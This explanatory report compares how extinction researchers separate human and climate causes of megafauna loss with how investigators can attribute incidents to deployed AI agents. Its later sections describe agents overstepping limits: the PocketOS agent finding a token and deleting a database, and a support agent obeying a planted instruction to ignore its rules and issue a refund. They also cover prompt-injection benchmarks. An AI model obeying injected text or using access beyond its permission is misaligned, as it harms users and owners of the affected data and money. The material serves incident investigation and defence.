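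Bartlett, Williams and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness despite uncertainty*, divided the data more finely, into 14 regions and steps of 4,000 years, with a separate climate reconstruction for each region. Their best models explained about 75% of the variation over 80,000 years. Human arrival alone accounted for about 60% of that explained variation and climate alone for 25%, while the remaining 15% could be due to either. They then left out each region in turn and tried to predict its extinctions from the others. The predictions were good for Europe and Tasmania, but in Central Asia and tropical Asia the model predicted far more extinctions than the fossil record shows. Human arrival evidently did not have the same effect everywhere, which fits the idea that animals in southern Asia had adapted to earlier human species, although a poor fossil record could produce the same gap.

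Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, used human population size as the measure of exposure. They took all 351 mammal species known to have died out in the last 126,000 years, let the extinction rate vary with one factor at a time, and simulated how many species would have remained at each date. Human population density reproduced the actual decline with 96.0% accuracy and global temperature with 63.6%. A model with a constant extinction rate scored 59.4%, so temperature did no better than chance.

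The 96% is less decisive than it sounds because the human population grew while the number of species fell, and any other quantity that grew in a similar way would also have scored well. Of the 351 species, 80 disappeared after the year 1500, and hardly anyone doubts that people were responsible for those losses. Andermann and colleagues acknowledge that one global temperature curve can't capture local climates, though they expect most regions to have followed the same broad trends.

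These four studies come from two groups of researchers, so they are not four independent confirmations. All five people who wrote the 2012 study also worked on Bartlett's, and Søren Faurby worked on both of the others. The two groups used different data and measures of climate. Both found that people explain more of the pattern than climate does, but they disagree about whether climate added much.

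### Human numbers in North America

Stewart and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by asking a narrower question. They tested whether large animals declined as the human population grew on one continent between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago. Nobody can count either population directly, so they used radiocarbon dates to estimate both. A century that yields twice as many dated mammoths as another probably had more mammoths.

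The data came from Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, and consisted of 521 dated animals and 938 dates from human sites. Broughton and Weitzel had added up the dates to draw a population curve for each group. Stewart and colleagues objected to that step. A radiocarbon date is a spread of possible years, often several centuries wide, and adding the spreads together mixes up how many animals died with how uncertain their dates are. Their alternative works as follows:

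1. Pick one possible year for each animal from its spread, and count the animals in each interval. This gives one possible history.
2. Test how well human numbers, temperature and the decay of old bones predict the counts in that history.
3. Repeat this for many possible histories and combine the results, so that the final estimates include the uncertainty about dates.

The estimated effect of human numbers was indistinguishable from zero whether the animals were analysed together, by type or by region. Temperature, estimated from a Greenland ice core, had a clearly positive effect, with fewer animals in colder periods. The result held when the study period was extended to between 20,000 and 10,000 years ago. Most of the final declines came near the start of the Younger Dryas, an abrupt return to cold about 12,900 years ago.

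This is evidence against the idea that a steadily growing population of hunters wore the animals down, but it is weaker evidence that humans played no role. Stewart and colleagues note that a few hunters who targeted mammoths could have harmed other species too, because mammoths shaped the vegetation those species lived on. The damage would then have depended little on how many people there were. Their model also assumes a steady relationship with temperature, so it could miss a population crash that followed sudden warming.

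### What a count of dated remains measures

The method depends on dated remains being a fair sample of the living population, an assumption archaeologists have argued about for years. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* (2021) describes a basic objection that it is often unclear what event each date represents and therefore what researchers are counting. *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions* (2025), a study of the Andes, acknowledges that critics have attacked the approach almost as widely as others have used it, but defends it as the only measure of past population readily available across many places and periods.

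Pelton, Mackie and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate population proxies do not exist between 11.7 and 15 ka*, argued that the North American record is too poor for this use. They made four main objections:

- Of the 442 human dates in the main period, 114 did not come from secure archaeological remains, and these were concentrated in the earliest centuries.
- Old bone decays, so earlier animals look rarer than they were.
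- Four sites supplied a third of the animal dates between 20,000 and 10,000 years ago. One was the Rancho La Brea tar pits in California, where the dates reflect when each pit was active.
- Going back in time, bones become rarer because of decay and the climate becomes colder. The two would therefore correlate even if temperature had no effect on the animals.

The original team responded in *Reply to: Accurate population proxies do not exist* (Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, 2022). They removed every human date that Pelton and colleagues had questioned, began the analysis at 14,200 years ago and got the same result. This also addresses the last objection, because the climate becomes warmer going back in time for much of the shorter period. Decay alone should therefore have made the correlation negative, but it was still positive. The team agreed that the data have serious limitations and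 that future studies should model shared trends explicitly.

The reply deals well with the doubtful dates and fairly well with the shared trend, but the record is still sparse. After the removals, at most 328 human dates from 104 sites represent a whole continent. Random error in measuring exposure usually makes its effect look smaller than it is, and human population size is much harder to measure here than temperature. The lack of a human effect is therefore the weaker of the team's two findings.

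Svenning and colleagues object more generally to climate accounts, and cite the 2021 study as an example. Populations of most species, including those that survived, shrink and shift when the climate changes. A correlation between animal numbers and temperature may therefore reflect an ordinary response to climate while explaining little about why some species never recovered. They add that most of the extinct species lived in temperate or tropical regions, and that many survived into the relatively stable climate of the last 11,700 years.

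They also cite a different measure of abundance, the spores of fungi that grow on the dung of large plant-eaters. In eastern North America the spores declined before the Younger Dryas began, which would rule out that cold spell as the cause of the main decline. The dated remains used by Stewart and colleagues become more common in the same period and decline only afterwards. Both measures are indirect, and the dispute depends more on when the animals declined than on the choice of statistical model.

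In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (2023), Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues estimated past population sizes from the genomes of 139 surviving species rather than from fossils. Svenning, who worked on both papers, and his colleagues report that more than 90% of the species declined strongly and that larger species declined more. Bergman and colleagues associate the declines with the spread of people, not with climate. Pelton's objections don't apply to this method because it needs no dated bones.

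### Doses for an AI agent

An investigator testing whether agents raise the risk of loss can measure exposure to them in several ways, and harness logs make most of these easier to measure than prehistoric hunting is.

| Dose | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Times somebody starts the agent | One session may contain three actions and another three thousand |
| Actions | Tool calls that the harness carries out | Reading a file counts as much as deleting a database |
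| Permissions | What the agent's passwords and tokens allow | The risk may jump at one permission and not change with the others |
| Autonomy | Share of actions that no person approves | People may allow more autonomy on easy tasks, which hides the risk |

Measuring losses per task or per action can reverse a comparison between agents and people. In an invented example, agents cause 12 losses per 10,000 tasks and people cause 4, so agents look three times as dangerous. But if an agent takes 30 actions per task and a person takes five, agents cause 0.4 losses per 10,000 actions and people cause 0.8, so agents look half as dangerous. Both calculations are correct. A manager deciding who should do a task needs the rate per task, because the extra actions are part of how the agent does it. An engineer deciding how often to require approval may need the rate per action.

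Irreversible losses also flatten the curve, because something already destroyed can't be destroyed again. If each action had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying a particular database, again an invented figure, the chance of losing it would be 63% after 1,000 actions and 86% after 2,000. Doubling the number of actions would raise the chance of loss by much less than double, even though each action was as dangerous as before. An investigator who saw the curve flatten might wrongly conclude that the agent had become more careful.

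### From a rate to a probability of causation

The attributable fraction is the share of losses among exposed tasks that would not have happened without the exposure. Epidemiologists calculate it from the relative risk, RR, which is the loss rate with the exposure divided by the rate without it:

$$\text{attributable fraction} = \frac{RR - 1}{RR}$$

With the invented rates of 12 losses per 10,000 tasks for agents and 4 for people, RR is 3 and the fraction is 2/3. If people had done the agents' 10,000 tasks, they would have caused about four losses, so the agents account for eight of the 12.

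Concluding that any one of the 12 losses has a 67% chance of being due to the agent requires several assumptions.

**The tasks are comparable.** People's loss rate on their own tasks must match the rate they would have had on the agents' tasks. This assumption is the most likely to fail.

**The 67% figure assumes that agents never prevent a loss.** If agents avoided three of the four losses that people would have caused on the same tasks, only one of the agents' 12 losses would have happened anyway. The agents would then have caused 11 of the 12, or 92%, though the rates would still be 12 and 4. So if the tasks are comparable, the true share is at least 67% and could be as high as 100%.

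Yearly figures can miss the harm an agent does by bringing a loss forward. If an agent deletes a file in March that a faulty disk would have destroyed in June, the figures show no extra loss for the year. But the agent still caused the March loss, and the user went without the file for three months.

The 67% is an average over all the agents' losses, so it gives the probability that the agent caused a particular loss only if nothing else is known about the case. A log that shows an administrator typing the delete command brings that probability close to zero, and one that shows the agent sending it brings the probability close to 100%. The 67% is therefore most useful when the log is missing.

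The rates are also uncertain because serious losses are rare. If the 12 and 4 are actual counts from 10,000 tasks each, the usual 95% interval for RR runs from about 0.97 to 9.3, which includes 1, or no effect. With ten times as many tasks and the same rates, the interval for RR runs from about 2.1 to 4.3, and the interval for the fraction runs from about 52% to 77%. Few companies will have enough losses of their own to calculate a useful figure.

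The fraction does not measure the agent's share of responsibility either, because the fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%.

### When agents get the riskier tasks

Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both the exposure and the outcome, and so creates or hides a link between them. The most likely confounder here is the task. In the invented example below, 14 of every 10,000 risky tasks lead to a loss, compared with 2 of every 10,000 safe ones, whether an agent or a person does them. Agents do mostly risky tasks, such as moving databases, while people do mostly safe ones.

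| Who does the tasks | Risky tasks | Losses from risky tasks | Safe tasks | Losses from safe tasks | Total losses per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 8,000 | 11.2 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 11.6 |
| People | 2,000 | 2.8 | 8,000 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

RR is 2.6 and the attributable fraction is 62%, but the agents have no effect. These totals are almost the same as the 12 and 4 above, so an investigator who had only the totals could not tell whether an agent was dangerous or had just been given dangerous work.

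Comparing tasks of similar risk solves the problem in this example. Among risky tasks, agents and people both lose 14 per 10,000, so RR is 1. RR is also 1 among safe tasks. In practice, nobody can be sure they have recorded everything that makes a task risky. A company can avoid relying on those records by assigning tasks to agents and people at random. It would need many tasks to measure a rare loss, and it should not run the experiment on data it can't restore.

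The investigator should classify each task by what was known before it began. The PocketOS job, for example, looked safe until the agent found the token and used it. Classifying that job as risky because of how it ended would count the agent's choice as a feature of the task, and the comparison would then understate the agent's effect.

### When the test set creates the pattern

A benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, can also create a misleading pattern. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, studied ActBench, a safety benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. They asked whether attacks worked better through responses from outside services or through local sources, such as files and the agent's stored memory. Service responses carried 84.9% of the 9,199 successful attacks, which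 makes them look like the main danger.

But the benchmark's designers had put most of the attacks in service responses. Each attack task is paired with a harmless version, and 225 (84.6%) of the 266 pairs that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could label used service responses. The success rate was about 58% for service responses and 56% for local sources.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also adjusted for the type of attack and the type of harmful behavior, and found an odds ratio of 1.15 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02), where 1 means no difference. The interval includes considerable effects in either direction, so the data don't show that the two routes are equally dangerous. The researchers concluded only that they could not separate the agents' behavior from the way the benchmark was built.

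They also had trouble measuring exposure. They could find the moment when the agent first read the planted text in 97% of the service attacks but only 69% of the local ones. Among the runs where they found it, local attacks succeeded more often (66% to 58%), which reverses the small difference in the full data. Before calculating any results, they had decided that they needed to find this moment in at least 70% of the runs in each group. Because the local group fell just short, they declared the comparison unusable instead of lowering the minimum.

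Agents failed 13.5% of the harmless service twins but only 8.8% of the harmless local ones. Neither group contained an attack, so the two groups of tasks must have differed in some other way. Epidemiologists call this a negative control, a comparison in which the suspected cause can't have had any effect. A company can run a similar check on its own records by looking up how often the kinds of task it now gives to agents led to losses when people did them. If those tasks already had a higher loss rate than the rest, the agents can't be responsible for that part of the difference.

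## Estimating what would have happened without one cause

Comparing groups can show that the use of agents is correlated with losses. To say what the agents caused, an investigator also needs to estimate what the same teams would have lost without them, which nobody can observe. Extinction researchers have the same problem when they estimate what would have happened without one cause. They either use a real place or period that resembles those conditions or build a model of them.

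### Islands that people reached late

Many islands lost their large animals much later than the continents did, whereas a worldwide change of climate should have killed them at about the same time in both places. Svenning and colleagues date the losses to about 7,500 years ago on Sardinia, 4,000 in the Antilles and 3,000 in New Caledonia, long after the ice age ended. People also settled many islands late. They reached the Caribbean and Madagascar only in the last few thousand years and New Zealand in the last thousand, according to *Scientists' warning*, a review of threats to island wildlife. The islands that people settled late therefore give some idea of what the continents might have kept if people had stayed away.

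The dates of extinctions and human arrival don't always match so closely. Andermann and colleagues found that Caribbean extinctions sped up around the time people arrived, but the range of possible dates for the change begins slightly before the earliest proposed arrival. In the Macaronesian islands, which include the Azores and the Canaries, Fernandez Palacios et al. (2025), in *A synthesis of terrestrial species extinctions in the Macaronesian Islands*, matched exactly half of the recorded losses of native species to the period of human occupation. They call this half a minimum estimate of the losses people may have caused. It is a true minimum only if none of those species would have died out without people, which dates alone can't show.

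A more serious objection is that the island comparison projects recent human behaviour and technology onto the distant past. Louys and colleagues (2021) argue this in *No evidence for widespread island extinctions after Pleistocene hominin arrival*, which examines every island that humans or their extinct relatives inhabited over the last 2.6 million years. Early arrivals often had minimal effects, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's summary of the study, *Past Humans Not the Cause of Island Extinctions* (2021). The effects of settlers who brought crops and livestock to an island 1,000 years ago are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a small band of hunters 40,000 years earlier.

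The objection weakens the argument that early hunters were to blame more than it strengthens the argument that climate was. Island animals still lived through the end of the ice age, although they may have avoided the most severe changes because the sea moderates an island's climate.

### Warm periods that the same animals survived

While islands let us compare different animals at the same time, we can also look at how the same kinds of animals fared in earlier warm periods. Mammoths and many other large species had already survived long, warm intervals between ice ages. Svenning and colleagues add that abrupt temperature swings, like those often blamed for the extinctions, had been typical of glacial climates for at least 1.5 million years. If the animals survived all this before modern humans spread, they would probably have survived the latest warming too.

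*Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* applied similar reasoning to 659 fossil dates and found no link between the extinctions and dryness or climatic variability over the last 120,000 years. It also estimated that the animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived, which is hard to reconcile with the first hunters rapidly exterminating them.

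The argument holds only if the latest warming resembled the earlier ones. The last ice age was not the coldest, but the warming after it could have differed in other ways. One proposal, which Svenning and colleagues cite, is that the relatively stable climate of the last 11,700 years caused the extinctions. The fossil record is also less complete for older periods, so earlier near-extinctions may have left no visible trace.

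Even a perfect match between warm periods would show only that warming alone did not kill these animals. They might still have survived the hunters if the climate had stayed cold. Investigators overlook the same kind of possibility when they dismiss a loose permission as a cause because it had existed for a year without trouble. That year shows that the permission was not enough by itself to cause a loss, but the loss may still have depended on it.

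### Madagascar

Researchers can make both comparisons on Madagascar because it has wet and dry regions and a record of earlier droughts, and because its people lived in different ways at different times. *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* (Godfrey, Klukkert and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence for four explanations for the extinctions: hunting by the first arrivals, drought, drought followed by hunting and fire, and a shift from foraging to farming and herding.

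They reject the first explanation because foragers had probably reached the island more than 4,000 years ago, while large animal populations collapsed only about 1,000 years ago. They also reject drought as the cause of the general collapse in the wetter zones. Chemical traces in stalagmites from Anjohibe cave, in the north-west, show that the vegetation there changed abruptly from trees to grass between 1,100 and 1,000 years ago, while rainfall hardly changed. At the time, farmers and herders were spreading across the island, clearing and burning forest.

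In the driest zone, the decline began before farming spread. Rainfall dropped sharply from about 1,700 years ago, followed by a drought from about 1,600 to 900 years ago. Lakes became salty, trees died back, and dung-fungus spores became rarer. But the same species had survived droughts at least as bad, so Godfrey and colleagues doubt that this one alone would have driven them extinct. In their account, herds, hunting dogs and people crowded around the remaining water, and the spread of farming and herding then wiped out the weakened populations.

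Their account implies different answers for each zone and each cause.

| Zone | Without the drying | Without farming and herding |
|---|---|---|
| Wetter zones | Much the same collapse | No general collapse 1,000 years ago |
| Driest zone | A later decline, then probably extinction | An early decline, then probably recovery for many species |

An investigator would conclude that drought started the decline in one zone and farmers started it in the others, but that the same cause made it permanent in every zone. A single finding for the whole island would hide the difference in what started the decline.

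The argument that the first hunters caused the collapse depends on when they arrived. Some archaeologists think people first arrived only slightly more than 1,000 years ago and attribute the older cut marks on bones to natural damage or careless digging. If they are right, people and animals did not coexist for thousands of years, and the collapse followed soon after arrival. Godfrey and colleagues answer that a careful recent excavation produced hippopotamus bones with very similar marks, and that disputed bones have been newly dated to about 3,500 and 1,600 years ago.

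Separating farming from other changes of the same period is also difficult. Hixon, Douglass and colleagues (2021) found in *Late Holocene spread of pastoralism coincides with endemic megafaunal extinction on Madagascar* that herding spread as the native animals disappeared, but coinciding dates don't show which of the herders' activities contributed to the extinctions. The case for the wetter zones also rests on fewer fossils, since about 80% of the dated remains of extinct species come from the drier region.

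### Simulating mammoths without hunters

No island or earlier period matches Eurasia at the end of the last ice age exactly. Fordham, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Process-explicit models reveal pathway to extinction for woolly mammoth using pattern-oriented validation*, therefore simulated the mammoths' last 21,000 years and then removed the hunting. The method works as follows:

1. **Climate.** Start with existing simulations of past temperature and rainfall across Eurasia.
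2. **Habitat.** Find the climate at each place and time that left a dated mammoth fossil. Together these give the range of conditions that mammoths tolerated. Draw 1,862 narrower versions of that range, because the true one is uncertain, and map the suitable land for each in steps of 25 years.
3. **People.** Use a separate model, based on genetics and past climate, to produce 10,000 possible histories of where people lived and in what relative numbers.
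4. **Population and hunting.** In each square of the map, let mammoths breed, move, die and fall to hunters. Very small populations have extra trouble recovering.
5. **Many versions.** Vary the uncertain quantities together, including breeding rates, movement and hunting, to make more than 90,000 versions of the model. Run each once.
6. **Selection.** Score every version against the population trend in ancient DNA, the time and place of final extinction estimated from fossils, and the sites where mammoths are known to have lived. Keep the best 1%, about 900 versions.
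7. **Removal.** Set hunting to zero in those versions, run them again and compare.

With hunting included, people made mammoths disappear up to 4,000 years earlier in some regions. Without hunting, mammoths were more numerous throughout, and their survival beyond 3,800 years ago, their estimated extinction date, rose by 24%.

The selected versions also predicted that mammoths survived in parts of mainland Siberia about 5,000 years longer than fossils had suggested, because they could not match the evidence otherwise. A separate study then reported mammoth DNA from Siberian soil that was only about 3,900 years old. This supports the model, unless the DNA is older and washed into younger soil.

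### Hastening a loss and causing it

A cause may hasten a loss that would have happened later anyway, or it may bring about a loss that would otherwise never have happened. The 4,000-year figure concerns hastening, because in the model a warming climate was already reducing mammoth numbers in those regions. The simulations are less conclusive about whether the species would have survived without hunters. Fordham and colleagues write that without hunting, mammoths might "perhaps" have avoided extinction in a few refuges, but mammoths also outlived the estimated extinction date in some of the runs with hunting.

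An investigator has to choose a cut-off date. Suppose one department uses agents and another doesn't, and each has 100 old servers. By June, 20 servers have failed in the first department and 10 in the second. By December, 30 have failed in each. With a June cut-off, the agents appear to have doubled the failures. With a December cut-off, they appear to have caused none, although ten servers failed months early. A report that gives the result for only one date is misleading, and an investigator who picks the date after seeing the results can get either answer.

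Hastening a harm can also matter more when the harm is irreversible, because a delay leaves time to prevent it. For example, data due to be deleted later would have been lost anyway only if nobody would have copied it in the meantime.

### How a model can fit the past and still mislead

Fordham and colleagues could use fossils and DNA to check only their model's account of what happened with hunters present. No such evidence exists for a world without hunters, so the estimate of what would have happened there depends entirely on the model including the right causes and giving each the right weight.

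The evidence did little to determine those proportions. The plausible range of hunting rates looked much the same after the selection as before, so versions with heavy and light hunting had fitted about equally well. Fordham and colleagues acknowledge that different combinations of settings can fit closely and lead to different ecological interpretations, but maintain that using several targets at once avoided this problem. Although the targets considerably narrowed the plausible ranges for the mammoths' habitat and breeding, the size of the hunting effect still depends partly on the range of hunting rates the researchers chose to try.

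Svenning and colleagues raise a different objection to models of this type. The habitat component learns from places where mammoths lived, but people were hunting mammoths in northern Siberia as early as 45,000 years ago. If hunters had already wiped out the mammoths in some of the milder regions, the model would treat those regions as climatically unsuitable. Setting hunting to zero would not correct this, because the habitat map would still reflect the earlier hunting, so the model would attribute some of the hunters' effect to climate.

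Fordham and colleagues describe the result as a world without humans, but they removed only hunting. The comparison therefore excludes any harm people did by disturbing habitats or blocking migration routes.

The same problem can arise with a model of a computer system. In a hypothetical case, a 300 GB disk fills up after 30 days and the database stops saving new orders, which are permanently lost. An agent's temporary files and customers' uploads both use the disk, but the monitoring system records only the total growth, 10 GB a day.

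| Assumed daily growth | Fits the record? | Disk full without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 GB, customers 8 GB | Yes | After about 38 days |
| Agent 8 GB, customers 2 GB | Yes | After 150 days |

Both models fit the past data perfectly. In one, the agent brought the failure forward by about a week. In the other, it did so by four months, and somebody would probably have bought a larger disk in that time. To choose between the models, the investigator needs a measurement that separates the two causes, such as the size of the files the agent created, rather than more data on total growth.

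### Comparison groups for deployed agents

A company can estimate the effect of its agents using records from before it adopted them, data from similar teams that don't have them, or both. The old records serve the same purpose as earlier warm periods, and the similar teams serve the same purpose as islands without people. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), earlier industry reports on code quality simply divided time into before and after Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Because many agents now leave identifiable traces in the code they change, researchers can also compare projects that openly use agents with projects that don't.

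The following invented figures use both comparisons. They give losses per 10,000 changes to a company's software.

| Teams | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given agents | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Not given agents | 4 | 6 | +2 |

Losses rose by five in the first group. They also rose by two among the other teams, perhaps because the software became more complex. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives an estimated effect of three extra losses, a method economists call difference in differences. If we compared the first group only with its own past, we would attribute all five to the agents.

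The estimate is correct only if losses on the teams with agents would also have risen by two without the agents. Nobody can check that directly, but it is more believable if losses in the two groups rose and fell together for several years before the agents were introduced. Because both groups started at 4 losses, it doesn't matter whether the background trend added two losses or increased them by half. If the teams with agents had started at 8, the first would give 10 and the second 12, and the company would have to decide which to use.

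The company would need a lot of data to distinguish the effect from zero. With 10,000 changes per group in each period, the approximate 95% interval for the effect would run from about −6 to 12. With 100,000, it would run from just above 0 to about 6.

A staged rollout makes the comparison stronger. The company gives agents to a few teams at a time, in random order, and compares them with the teams still waiting. If agents cause losses, each team's losses should rise when that team gets its agent, whatever the date. People's spread across the islands resembled a staged rollout, but the order wasn't randomized.

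The company also has to track outcomes for long enough to see effects that build up over time. *Agentic Much?* (2026) summarises a difference-in-differences study of projects that adopted Cursor, in which work sped up in the first two months while code complexity and automated warnings increased over time. An average can also mislead by hiding differences between projects. In *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), quality generally worsened and stayed worse after agents arrived in projects with the least developed AI practices. In projects with more developed practices, quality worsened at first, but the problem later eased.

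### What breaks the comparison

Teams that volunteer to use agents may differ from the rest. If the volunteers in the invented example were about to start a risky data migration that would have raised their losses to 8 even without agents, the agents' true effect is 1, not 3. Refusals to take part can also bias the estimate. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that more developers were declining to join its productivity experiment because they did not want to work without AI. METR concluded that this probably made AI's effect on speed look smaller than it was. The experiment did not measure losses, but a study of losses could be biased in the same way.

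If managers drop a second approval for the teams that get agents, the figure of 3 measures the combined effect of both changes. Teams can also change how they work. *20 months on a platform for real-time quality analysis of video streams* (2026), an engineer's blog post, describes a team whose change-failure rate rose from about 8% to 17% after it adopted agents, while the number of code changes per release grew from two to ten. If the rate counts failed releases and each change carries an independent risk, about 34% of the larger releases would have failed at the old risk per change. The actual rate was 17%, so on those assumptions the risk per change fell even though releases failed more often.

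Spillover occurs when agents affect teams that don't have them. Suppose agents produce so much code that reviewers have less time for everyone, and this causes one of the two extra losses in the comparison group. Without agents anywhere, both groups would have risen only to 5, so the comparison understates the true effect on the teams with agents, which is 4. Some evidence suggests that spillover happens in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, comments had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on changes made with AI, and to 46% on changes made without it. Overstretched reviewers would explain both declines, but so would programmers using AI without saying so.

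Teams that don't use agents are also disappearing. DX (2026), a company that measures software teams' work, reported 95% AI adoption and noted that even developers outside that group were merging AI-generated code. A company that wants a comparison group may have to deliberately keep some teams from using agents. Otherwise, it can vary something narrower, such as whether agents may delete data without approval, and estimate only the effect of that permission.

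### Failure rates with and without agents

Several studies from 2026 compare agents' work with people's, mostly by counting reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed code changes in public projects for 90 days. People's changes had a revert rate of 11.5%, compared with 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Cognition's Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were too close to the human rate to tell apart.

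Kraishan took the human sample from 810 projects where agents also worked, but the agents' figures include changes from other projects too. All five agents together proposed 9,750 changes in the 810 projects, while the Codex revert rate alone is based on 17,756, so at least 8,000 Codex changes came from projects with no human sample. This could matter a good deal, because *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that about two-fifths of the variation in how long proposed changes take to resolve lies between projects. Users also chose which tasks to give to agents, as Kraishan acknowledges.

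There is no settled way to measure revert rates. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports a rate of 1.1% for Claude Code, 32% below the human rate, whereas Kraishan reports 10.5% for the same agent. Kraishan searched for revert messages among all later changes to the same file, so that figure may include reverts of other changes.

Results on other measures are mixed. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found changes that might break other software in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of people's. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) compared changes of similar size from the same months and parts of Google, and found that AI-generated code took more effort to review and used more computing power.

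In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company that had told its staff to double their output, AI use looked harmful, apparently because the people who used it were busier. Within a week of a change made with AI, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which faulty code should not cause. The study's direct estimate of the difference between the two effects was 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero.

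The most alarming figure, a 242.7% rise in incidents per merged code change, has the weakest comparison. It comes from Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) explains that the company correlated such measures with AI use as teams adopted more of it, and the description of the method includes no group working without agents. In the invented example, the same approach would have produced the 5, not the 3.

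None of these studies measures permanent loss. Revert rates mostly count mistakes that people could undo, since a revert normally restores the earlier code, and an incident may end with everything recovered. A company could measure permanent loss by recording whether the data in each incident was still missing after 30 days. However, if one loss in ten were permanent, the company in the invented example would need about a million changes per group and period to estimate the effect on permanent losses as precisely as it could estimate the effect on all losses with 100,000.

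## Re-running the agent from a saved point

Comparisons between teams estimate what agents do on average. To study a single incident, an investigator can replay it by re-running the agent many times from a saved point before the loss, with one thing changed.

In a hypothetical example, an agent deletes a database in 40 of 100 replays with its original instructions, and in 2 of 100 after the investigator rewords an ambiguous sentence. The task, model and tools are the same in both sets of replays, so the difference must come from the wording or from chance. Replay therefore avoids the confounding that occurs when agents get riskier tasks than people.

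### What a replay changes and what it measures

The state is the condition of the world at the saved point, including files, databases and running programs. The recorded history is all the input the model had received by then, including its instructions, its own earlier messages and the results its tools had returned. The intervention is the one thing the investigator changes. The distribution of outcomes is the share of replays that end in each way, and estimating it takes more than one replay because model outputs are usually partly random.

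*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an open-source tool that works this way. In its main example, a customer-support agent receives a message containing a planted order to ignore its rules and issue a full refund, and the agent obeys. The tool offers five interventions, and the table's last column shows how each applies to this example.

| Intervention | What the investigator changes | In the refund case |
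|---|---|---|
| Resample | Nothing, but the model chooses again at one step | Let the model decide about the refund again |
| Action | What the model does at that step | Make it refer the request to a manager |
| Observation | What a tool returns | Show the order as already refunded |
| Context | The recorded history | Delete the planted order from the message |
| Policy | The model, from that step onwards | Let a different model finish the case |

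Shah bases attribution on resampling the agent's choice at a given step. If the new choices often prevent the refund, the outcome was still open at that step. If the refund follows every time, something had already determined the outcome.

### Finding the step that settled the refund

Suppose the agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The figures below are invented. For each step, the investigator keeps everything before it unchanged, lets the model choose again at that step and runs the agent to the end, repeating this process 100 times.

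| Step resampled | Replays ending in a refund | Refunds avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 40 | 60 |
| 2. Decide to refund | 40 | 60 |
| 3. Issue the refund | 98 | 2 |
| 4. Write the confirmation | 100 | 0 |

Looking up the order had nothing to do with the refund, but resampling that step prevents as many refunds as resampling the decision. This is because the agent then has to make every later choice again, including the decision at step 2. We therefore can't identify the cause from the size of the effect. Shah instead picks the last step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. The 95% interval for refunds avoided is about 50 to 70 at step 2 and 0 to 5 at step 3, which makes step 2, the decision, the last step that qualifies. Someone reading only the log might have picked step 3, when the money was sent.

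The rule has a weakness, which is that its answer can depend on the number of replays. With 1,000 replays and the same rates, the interval at step 3 would run from about 1% to 3%. That excludes zero, so the rule would select a step that hardly mattered. A measure from Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, avoids this problem:

$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

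$h_t$ is the history after step $t$, and $V(h_t)$ is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from there. In the refund case, success means no refund. $V$ is 0.60 before the decision, 0.02 after it and 0 once the agent has issued the refund. The decision therefore accounts for 58 of the 60 percentage points lost, and running more replays would not change this.

To find out why the agent decided as it did, which neither measure shows, the investigator can delete the planted order and replay the whole case. If 1 of 100 replays then ends in a refund, down from 40, the relative risk is 40 and the attributable fraction is 97.5%. The agent made the decision but would rarely have made it without the attacker's message.

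Replay could also show whether a confirmation prompt would have stopped the PocketOS agent. Someone with the full session could restore it to the moment before the delete request, have a mock version of Railway's API return an "are you sure?" prompt, and count how often the agent went ahead.

Shah tested the tool only on small artificial models whose causes of failure were known. In a three-step model, it correctly identified the middle step as the cause. In another model, where two steps jointly caused the failure, it divided the effect between them using Shapley values, which the next section explains. These tests show that the calculations work, but not that the tool finds the cause of real failures. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools, and the paper excludes real tools with side effects.

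### Replaying real coding agents

Shen and colleagues replayed agents on more realistic work. They ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests that check each fix. They studied failed runs from the 21 tasks that the agent had solved between two and six times. This selection excludes tasks the agent always failed, where no step in a run can have turned a success into a failure.

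To restore a run, they started a fresh copy of the system, reran the recorded commands, and compared every output and changed file with the record. They discarded the run if anything differed other than details such as timestamps. They could rebuild 74% of the runs they tried and ended up with 47 failed runs. Each needed about 331 continuations, so a replay study of even one incident will probably take hundreds of runs.

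The chance of success usually fell early, while the agent was still reading files. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit. In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations started just before step 6 and in none of the 32 started just after it. Step 6 was a file search that led the agent to the wrong part of the code.

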